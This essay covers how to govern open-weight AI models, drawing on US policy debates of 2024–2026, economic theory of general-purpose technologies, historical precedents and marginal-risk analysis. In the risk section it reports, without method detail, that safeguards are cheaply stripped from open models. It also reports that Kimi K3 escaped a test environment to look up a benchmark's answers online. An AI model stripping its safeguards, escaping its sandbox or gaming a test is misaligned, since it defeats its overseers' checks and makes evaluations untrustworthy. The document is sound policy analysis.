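# Whether the history of general-purpose technologies suggests how to govern open-weight AI models

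## Open-weight models and the appeal to history

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model without going through the developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else sends requests to a service that the developer or a partner operates.

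Companies, officials and researchers disagree about whether releasing model weights needs its own rules. They often cite older technologies as precedents, including steam power, electricity, encryption, open-source software, the Internet, nuclear technology and genetic engineering. The debate is mostly about foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks.

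### What a release contains

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes how training produces a model's weights. A developer trains a model on many examples, which for a language model can mean trillions of small units of text called tokens. The weights are a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts towards an objective the developer has chosen. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Nobody wrote these numbers by hand, and programmers cannot read them the way they read source code.

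A model's components include its weights, training data, code, documentation and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), and a developer can publish or withhold each separately. Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Lv does not list training data. Outsiders can run K3 and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Without the original data, they cannot repeat the training or check what went into it.

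A licence can also withhold permissions. Moonshot requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Open-source software licences, by contrast, let anyone read, change and redistribute the source code. Willison credited Moonshot with writing "open weight" rather than "open source". The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, does use "open weight", but the company's product page for the same model states that "Kimi K3 is open source". People use the two labels loosely, which matters here because calling a model "open source" lends it the reputation of open-source software even though its terms are different.

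NTIA treats openness as a spectrum because many arrangements fall between fully closed and fully open. At the closed end, users type into a web page or connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. A developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release components in stages, over weeks or years, so that problems can surface before more people have access. A more open option is to post the weights for download under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. At the open end, weights, code, data and documentation are all public. A company can also combine open and closed arrangements by building a closed product on an open base model.

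According to NTIA, publishing a model's weights has three main consequences. Users can customise the model in ways the developer did not plan, usually with far less money and skill than training a new one would take. They can run it on their own machines without sharing their data. The developer cannot take the weights back or see what people do with them.

However, people who can download a model cannot always run it. Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device and others need specialised hardware. K3 needs specialised hardware, so most people who use it will do so through a hosting company. Willison counted seven providers on one marketplace on the day the weights came out, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot.

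In the Federal Register notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US agency NTIA wrote that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had a clear or agreed definition. It asked the public whether the test should be the number of recipients, and suggested 10,000 entities, a million entities or open publication as possible thresholds. In its report five months later, NTIA chose no number. It counted a model as open if the developer had released the weights to the public, by download or some other route. By that definition, a model on a public website is widely available even if hardly anyone has downloaded it, while a model held by 10,000 approved laboratories is not.

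### The 2024 inquiry and US policy since

The notice came out of an October 2023 executive order in which President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on "dual-use" foundation models with widely available weights. Dual-use means usable for both good and serious harm. The order defined a dual-use model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

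NTIA published its questions on 26 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to answer. In question 6a, it asked in what ways policy on open-source software is analogous to the availability of model weights, and whether the history of open-source software, open data and other "open" initiatives holds lessons. In two related questions, it asked for historical examples showing whether weights comparable to those of closed systems tend to become public anyway, and asked which kinds of organisation should lead on which parts of governance.

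After receiving 332 comments and holding two public events, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. It presented this course as a continuation of long-standing American support for wide access to digital technology, and so relied on precedent. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered little insight into future releases, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had already built or released the dangerous model.

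The finding is now out of date. It concerned the models of 2024, and open-weight models have since come much closer to the best closed ones. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that by July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese.

US policy has moved from neutrality on open models to support for them. In July 2025 the Trump administration wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* that the decision to release a model openly belongs to the developer, and that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". It argued that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and it wanted those standards to be American. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing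 despite China concerns* (2025) called the support somewhat unexpected, since some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

That is still broadly the position. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, and on 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for testing them. Under it, companies voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Open-weight models are exempt, although people familiar with the plan thought a leap in capability could bring them in later, according to American press reports cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also says it does not restrict open models after release. Outsiders have had to rely on such accounts because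 the administration had still not published the text in October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the framework in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*. It was also still unclear which models the framework covers.

Policy on Chinese open-weight models is less settled. The tool officials mention most is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations with which American firms may not trade in controlled goods and technology without a licence. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had still not listed Chinese open-weight developers over the copying allegations against them, according to *Washington Is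 Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### The dispute of July 2026

The fullest public argument over this took place within about two weeks. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3 was cheap, and Moonshot claimed that it rivalled the best American models, but British and American government testers found its cyber capabilities well below those of other leading models. Chris McGuire,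 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, summarised their result as a gap of about six months.

In 2025, officials drafted several measures against Chinese models, including a rule requiring American companies that hosted them to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared for innovation blocked every draft. K3 revived the effort, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The administration then defended open-weight models but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale.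 Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights.

On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) counted 25 initial signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32, including OpenAI. Google signed within days, and a later version of the letter lists more than 200 signatories. Although OpenAI signed, Dean W. Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported.

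The signatories write that in the 1980s the pioneers of open-source software challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and that open-source software now underlies most of the Internet and much of the government's own work. They hold that the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. They argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, create competition among developers and cloud companies, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

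They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers' and reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that openness made software more secure and may do the same for AI.

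Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and had not signed, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot posted the weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had by then accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He accepted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. He also argued that a ban would not address the danger, because the people who misuse models for attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

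Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, a risk that is the same whether or not the weights are public. His second fear is that people will misuse AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this case because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the model. He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release.

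He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition at least for some uses. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He did not claim to know that open models are more dangerous overall, and wanted tests to decide that.

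Neither camp wants to prohibit open weights, and both would use targeted law against unlawful distillation. They disagree mostly about timing. Both favour evaluation, but the signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants compulsory tests before anyone can download a model. Developers cannot recall weights, so a rule adopted only after demonstrated harm will probably come too late for the model that caused it. Amodei acknowledged, however, that compulsory tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. Outside the industry, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also supports such tests, arguing that market access for all models, Chinese ones included, should depend on passing them.

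### Which precedent, and for which rule

Four months later, in a joint report of 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee used a different precedent. They compared Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee had warned against that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later took years and billions of dollars. The chairmen infer that the government should act before dependence sets in, starting with an American alternative and a better record of which models are in use.

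The signatories of the July letter and the House chairmen are responding to the same downloads, and each group has a real precedent to cite, but the precedents concern different properties. The signatories can cite open-source software, which shows what happens when anyone may inspect and change a technology, while the chairmen can cite Huawei, which concerns reliance on a supplier under a rival government. The Huawei precedent applies less well to open-weight models because a downloaded model keeps working after the supplier has gone.

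People cite steam and electricity to argue for leaving a technology open and regulating its use, encryption to argue that trying to stop copying is futile, nuclear technology to argue for controlling scarce materials (Amodei's proposal on chips is a measure of this kind), and Internet standards to argue for rules that companies, governments and volunteers make together. A precedent supports a rule for model weights only if weights share the feature that made the rule succeed or fail the first time. Testing this means establishing, for each technology, what people did with it, what resulted, and whether the cause of that result is also present in open model weights, which anyone can copy.

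## General-purpose technologies and what the label can prove

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Examples include steam power, electricity and computers. People who want AI models released openly often place AI in this class and conclude that governments should treat it as they treated the earlier technologies. Whether that follows depends on what the technologies in this class have in common.

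### The economists' definition

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for a general-purpose technology in 1995. Most sectors must be able to use it, it must have room for continued improvement, and it must make research more productive in the sectors that use it, a property they called innovational complementarity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which saved energy and also let engineers design more efficient factories.

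Let z be the quality of the core technology and T the quality of what a user industry has built on it. If V(z, T) is the industry's gain, then ∂²V/∂z∂T > 0, which means that the industry gains more from improving its own inventions when the core is better, and vice versa.

General-purpose technologies create two externalities, meaning benefits that go to someone other than the person who pays for them. One is between the developer of the core technology and its users. If an improvement would cost the developer 12 and be worth 4 to each of five industries, society would gain 8 from it. But a developer who can charge for only half of the benefit would collect 10, and so does not make the improvement. The other is among the users. When hospitals adapt their work to a technology, they enlarge its market and give the developer a reason to improve it, which also helps banks and farms. The hospitals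 do not count that benefit when they decide how much to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that an ordinary market may produce too little innovation and produce it too late.

When a developer releases a model's weights, users pay nothing for the core technology and can adapt it freely, so they should invent more, but the developer earns less and has a weaker reason to train the next model. The theory gives governments a reason to take an interest in general-purpose technologies, but it does not settle whether the owners should give them away.

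The economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey use a broader list of six characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers help engineers design the chips for better computers. It enables many later inventions, and some of these change society and politics. It has no close substitutes, it has many applications, and it starts out crude and evolves. They include technologies with a single broad use if most of the economy relies on that use, so the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship qualify. They leave economic growth out of the definition. They argue that lasers meet all six conditions but caused no upheaval in the economy as a whole because they fitted into existing ways of working.

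Some scholars doubt that such a broad category is useful. The economic historian Alexander Field questioned whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form one. David and Wright worried, as the list of members grew, that the concept "may be getting out of hand". Moser and Nicholas (2004) tested whether electricity qualifies by counting patent citations, and found that electrical patents were less general than others. Bekar and colleagues reply that patents for household machines rarely mention the electricity they depend on. They also argue that evidence can show that a technology belongs in the category but can hardly show that it does not, because further research may find a characteristic that earlier scholars missed. That may suit historians of growth, but when it is so hard to rule a technology out, calling it general-purpose is little help in deciding how to govern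 it.

Three related terms differ in meaning from "general-purpose technology". A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, however many industries need it. Uranium enrichment is dual-use, though few industries need it. Infrastructure is a shared facility that others depend on, such as the electricity grid. An open standard is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, such as the Internet's rules for passing data between networks.

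People associate dual-use goods with export controls, infrastructure with duties of access and reliability, and standards with committees of engineers. Model weights can be dual-use, and they could become infrastructure if enough businesses came to depend on them. They are not a standard, because people run the weights directly instead of building their own version from a specification.

### Electricity's slow returns

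In a 1990 paper, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric dynamo, when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised measured productivity. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, the paper starts from the observation that New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

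David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that electric motors supplied well under half of one per cent of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s. The electrified share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. David and Wright put it at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Devine (1983) gives 78 per cent for 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

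Factory owners had good reason to delay electrification. Their existing plants still worked and were built around steam or water power, with heavy shafts and belts carrying motion to the machines. Many owners at first kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn them, with each motor driving a group of machines. Larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then remove the overhead shafts, build lighter single-storey factories, and arrange machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year.

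David and Wright treat rising wages as a cause equal in weight to electricity. Wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright also note that electricity prices fell and that the 1920s were a good time to build new plants.

David's account suggests that most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from changes users make around it, including new skills, new forms of organisation and new law. The account is a poorer guide to harm, because misusing a capable model may take little more than the model and a computer, whereas factories needed decades of rebuilding to profit fully from electric motors.

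### Whether AI qualifies

AI as a whole is probably a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of economic research, concludes that it meets all three criteria because nearly every sector can use it, its capabilities keep improving, and it enables inventions in fields such as medicine and finance. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a Gallup study which found that the use of AI at work had nearly doubled in two years.

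The evidence on further invention is narrower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who use AI experiment more with unfamiliar software libraries (packages of ready-made code) and combine them in new ways. This fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third criterion, but the evidence comes from software, the industry closest to AI.

Productivity gains have been harder to find. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports modest effects in labour force surveys and administrative records, and larger ones in experiments and studies of online freelancers. It attributes this to firms needing time to reorganise and make other investments. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, still warned against treating rapid adoption as an immediate transformation of productivity.

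Given electricity's history, we would expect AI's gains to be slow at first. But a technology that was going to disappoint would produce similar figures in its early years, so slow gains do not prove that AI will follow electricity's path. Nor do they rule out AI being a general-purpose technology, if Bekar and colleagues are right to leave growth out of the definition.

*How Organizations Use AI* also raises a problem for the claim that open weights spread the benefits of AI. If larger firms adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work more easily, the gap between firms could widen even when the models are broadly available. Freely available weights remove one obstacle for a small firm, but the firm still needs people who know how to use them.

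### Whether one set of weights qualifies

Bekar and colleagues hold that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge that a single artefact can rarely represent. The dynamo, for example, was one of several inventions, along with the alternator, the transformer and transmission lines, that made up the knowledge of how to generate and distribute electricity. By the same reasoning, a downloadable model such as Kimi K3 is a single product of AI and not itself a general-purpose technology, even if AI is one.

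A single AI model does not meet all the criteria for a general-purpose technology. It does have many uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can adapt one base model to very different tasks by prompting or fine-tuning it, and that they can fine-tune it without knowing how the developer built it. The European Union's AI Act calls such a model "general-purpose AI". But a published model file does not improve, because when users fine-tune it or the developer publishes a successor, the result is another file. Most models also have close substitutes, because rival models can do much of the same work. A general-purpose AI model in European law is therefore different from a general-purpose technology in economics.

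Delaying one dangerous release leaves the rest of the technology available, so it is much less drastic than a ban on electricity would have been. A rule against publishing any capable model would come closer to restricting the technology as a whole.

Wang and colleagues argue against any regulation of general-purpose models themselves, because the models' uses have so little in common that rules for them end up relying on technical measures such as size or computing power, which are often poor indicators of harm. They prefer rules on uses and effects, which cover the whole chain of people and institutions through which a harm occurs. Such rules work better for a bank or an employer, whom a regulator can find, than for someone who downloads weights to commit a crime.

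### The argument from precedent

People who argue from the history of these technologies seldom write the argument out. In full it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Governments governed general-purpose technologies best when they left the technology open and regulated particular uses.
3. Governments should therefore leave AI, including model weights, open and regulate particular uses.

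The first premise is probably true of AI as a whole and false of a single model, so the conclusion is broader than the premise supports. The second premise is weaker, because governments and scientists have treated general-purpose technologies in opposite ways. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes two cases that Vermeer regards as largely successful. The US government paid for the Internet's early development and then left its standards and networks to private organisations. In genetic engineering, part of the biotechnology that Bekar and colleagues count as general-purpose, scientists halted some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety restrictions. American states, by contrast, regulated the companies that sold electricity. Knowing only that a technology is general-purpose is therefore not enough to decide which approach to copy.

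A better version of the argument drops the label "general-purpose technology" and names a feature that made an earlier rule succeed or fail and that model weights share. Critics can then dispute a specific claim. For example, if American export controls on encryption software failed because people could copy the software at almost no cost, the same reason applies to weights. If they instead failed because American firms lost customers to foreign competitors, that reason applies only where foreign models are good enough to replace American ones.

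Economists call a technology general-purpose only once it has spread through the economy, so a list of these technologies leaves out the ones that failed. According to Bekar and colleagues, hydrogen fuel cells had many characteristics of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough to spread. The list would also omit a technology that early restrictions had stifled, or one that people had abandoned after open access led to a disaster. Counting the open technologies on the list therefore cannot show that openness helped.

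Advocates then choose their examples from the technologies that succeeded. Discourse Magazine's *Tech Innovation Dies in Darkness* (2024) defends open models by citing British textile machinery, Bessemer steel and open-source software. In 1774 Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and barred the workers who built it from emigrating, but Samuel Slater and Francis Cabot Lowell brought the designs to America anyway. The essay concludes from such cases that the benefits of open innovation usually far outweigh the drawbacks.

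A stolen loom was not a weapon that could kill thousands of people. A writer who started with more dangerous examples, such as enriched uranium and deadly viruses, could reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. The textile case mainly shows that the secret leaked. It doesn't show whether Britain would have done better by sharing its machines, and the essay acknowledges that the effect of the British policies is hard to separate from other causes.

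An essay in Discourse Magazine argues that experience has been a better guide than abstract reasoning, so critics who think history is a poor guide to AI must show why. This seems partly right. A government that wants to restrict publication should give reasons, and merely asserting that AI is unprecedented is not a reason. But the essay assumes that the precedents agree. Because they conflict, someone who picks electricity as the model has to defend that choice just as much as someone who picks genetic engineering.

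Some people who are optimistic about AI also believe it is different from earlier technologies. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), an enthusiastic paper on AI's effect on productivity, argues that AI is spreading through virtually all industries at once, whereas the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions began in particular sectors and regions.

Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Officials who delay a harmless model can lift the delay, though users lose its benefits in the meantime and may turn to a foreign rival. Nobody can retrieve dangerous weights once a developer has published them. This is a reason to ask the developer for evidence before release when the possible harm is grave, but a poor reason to restrict models whose worst misuse would be minor.

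### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, made a more systematic comparison, limited to generative AI. He compared it with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how these were governed. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The four also differ a good deal, which gave him a wider range of lessons.

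For each technology he summarised the history and listed similarities to AI and differences from it. He paid most attention to whether the people involved agreed on norms, whether there were physical things to control, and how governments worked with private organisations. He also rated each technology on four characteristics:

| Technology | Risk to security or safety | Dual-use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that someone can control |
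|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings depend on dates and definitions. The Internet gets a "no" for risk because its early developers foresaw few dangers to life or national security. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for dual use because Vermeer considers the policies of the mid-1970s and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. It would get a "yes" if dual use included any seriously harmful purpose.

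He concludes that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them", and recommends different precedents depending on how AI develops. If it proves very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may be useful. If the risks are minimal, the Internet is the better model. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he favours shared norms and guidelines like those of the geneticists, and urges caution about repeating the controls on encryption. He writes that policymakers should be wary of any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

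Open-weight models do not fit neatly into any of these futures. Advanced models are somewhat like nuclear technology in that training them takes a lot of specialised computing power, but copying the finished weights costs very little, as with encryption software. Vermeer's table does not capture this difference because he rated barriers to development but not the cost of copying.

He also draws on only four cases. Encryption is the only one without controllable physical assets and the one he calls a cautionary tale, so his warning about weights rests largely on that one case. He acknowledges in a note that the characteristics he associates with nuclear governance could also describe automated vehicles, which suggests they are too broad to determine a system of rules on their own.

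### Six features for comparing precedents

A comparison with model weights needs some features that Vermeer's table leaves out, chiefly those that concern what happens after release.

| Feature | What to ask about each technology | Why it affects the choice of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | How much money, skill and time does another working copy take? | Limits on distribution leak quickly when copies are cheap. |
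| Possibility of recall | Can anyone withdraw the copies already in use? | If not, a rule has to take effect before release. |
| Repair after release | Can someone correct a fault, and does the correction reach existing copies? | Openness can make a technology safer if corrections spread. |
| Dependence on scarce inputs | Does making or using it require materials, machines or skills that few people control? | Governments can license or inspect scarce inputs. |
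| Size and speed of the worst harm | How many people could one accident or misuse hurt, and how soon? | Small or slow harms leave time to learn from experience. |
| Agreement about the risk | Do the relevant experts, companies and governments accept the same account of the danger? | Voluntary limits and treaties are hard to sustain without it. |

Whether a technology can be recalled is a separate question from whether it can be repaired, since a developer cannot collect every copy of a program but can publish a correction that users install. The scarcity of inputs should also be assessed separately for making the technology and for using it, because a model that only a few companies can train may run on thousands of ordinary machines. Agreement about the risk depends on what people believe, and it can change after a single accident or a convincing test.

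How much each feature matters depends on the case, and a precedent can be useful for one rule and useless for another. Uranium can't be copied the way a file can, so nuclear controls are little help in deciding how to stop weights from spreading once they are public. They may still be of some use for advanced chips, which are physical, scarce and made by few companies.

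## How releasing weights changes risk

The added risk from releasing a model's weights depends on what people can do with the model that they could not do before, and on how well others have protected themselves by then.

### What the developer gives up

To prevent misuse, the developer of a closed model can train it to decline harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, look for suspicious patterns of use, and ban customers. Of these measures, only the training remains once the weights are released, and people can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money. The model-sharing website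 Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model versions whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning people damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

A developer that regrets a release can ask websites to take the files down, which stops some new downloads. It cannot delete the copies people already have, and they can share those with others. Even a limited release can become a public one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 1, which someone leaked online in March 2023 after Meta had offered it to researchers.

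Faults discovered after release are just as permanent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train its next model to behave differently, but each copy of K3 stays as it is until its owner replaces it.

Permanence also has advantages. AISI points out that users of an open-weight model can depend on it, since no provider can alter or withdraw it. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, and Kapoor and colleagues note that scientists then cannot repeat experiments on them.

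The developer can also no longer see how people use the model. Users may run it on their own machines, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host knows which models its customers run and could watch for misuse on the developer's behalf, but nobody can do this when the model runs on a user's own machine.

For now, the hardware that the largest models need pushes most users towards companies that host them. Meta trained Llama 2, an earlier open-weight model, on Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Holding K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 20 of those chips and leave almost no memory for the text being processed. Newer chips hold more, but K3 is still far too big for an ordinary computer.

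This obstacle won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, and it shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Using a hosted model is also cheap. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

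### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. If a model gives out information that anyone can find on Wikipedia, publishing its weights adds little danger, however alarming the information sounds. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security. One of their own examples was sexual imagery that people make of others without consent:

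1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals or online groups who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
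3. Establish what defences already exist. Social media platforms can remove such images, and a non-profit organisation called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People had adapted open image models to depict specific individuals, and non-experts found the results much easier to use than Photoshop. Developers of closed image models could block such requests.
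5. Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, but platforms and authorities can act against versions that someone has tailored to this use.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people can go on misusing the old ones.

They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in this case, and cited several incidents in which real people were harmed. This is the best-documented misuse of open models. Özcan and colleagues also cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, which Meta's licence forbade, as evidence that licence terms are hard to enforce. Writing in July 2025, they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating that as proof of safety.

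Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion about software that automatically finds security flaws. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. These assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but are much less safe now that open-weight models can carry out long attacks on their own, at least in tests.

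Their evidence on biology is also dated. The two studies they cited found that language models gave little more help than the Internet to someone seeking information for a biological attack. AISI has since reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. A search engine does none of this, so a study that compared a 2023 model with web search is weak evidence about a model released today.

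The method itself has held up better. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The six were not necessarily wrong, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the method covers only risks people already know about and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not a sufficient basis for deciding whether a developer should release a model.

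#### The rising baseline

In 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard is "a moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any developer failing the test.

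If each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 3 per cent of its current level, a reviewer could fairly call each increase insubstantial. But after 24 releases the chance would have roughly doubled, since 1.03²⁴ is about 2.03.

Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Constantin reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, its successor K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7 per cent. K3.1 Pro is a very large improvement on K3, which was only about three months older, but it adds nothing beyond what V4.1-Flash can do.

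Closed models are also a doubtful baseline because their safeguards may not work. If a closed model's safeguards keep criminals from using its most dangerous abilities, releasing an open model with the same abilities would add a great deal of risk, but it would add less if the safeguards are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to check how well the safeguards work before assuming that the closed model is safe.

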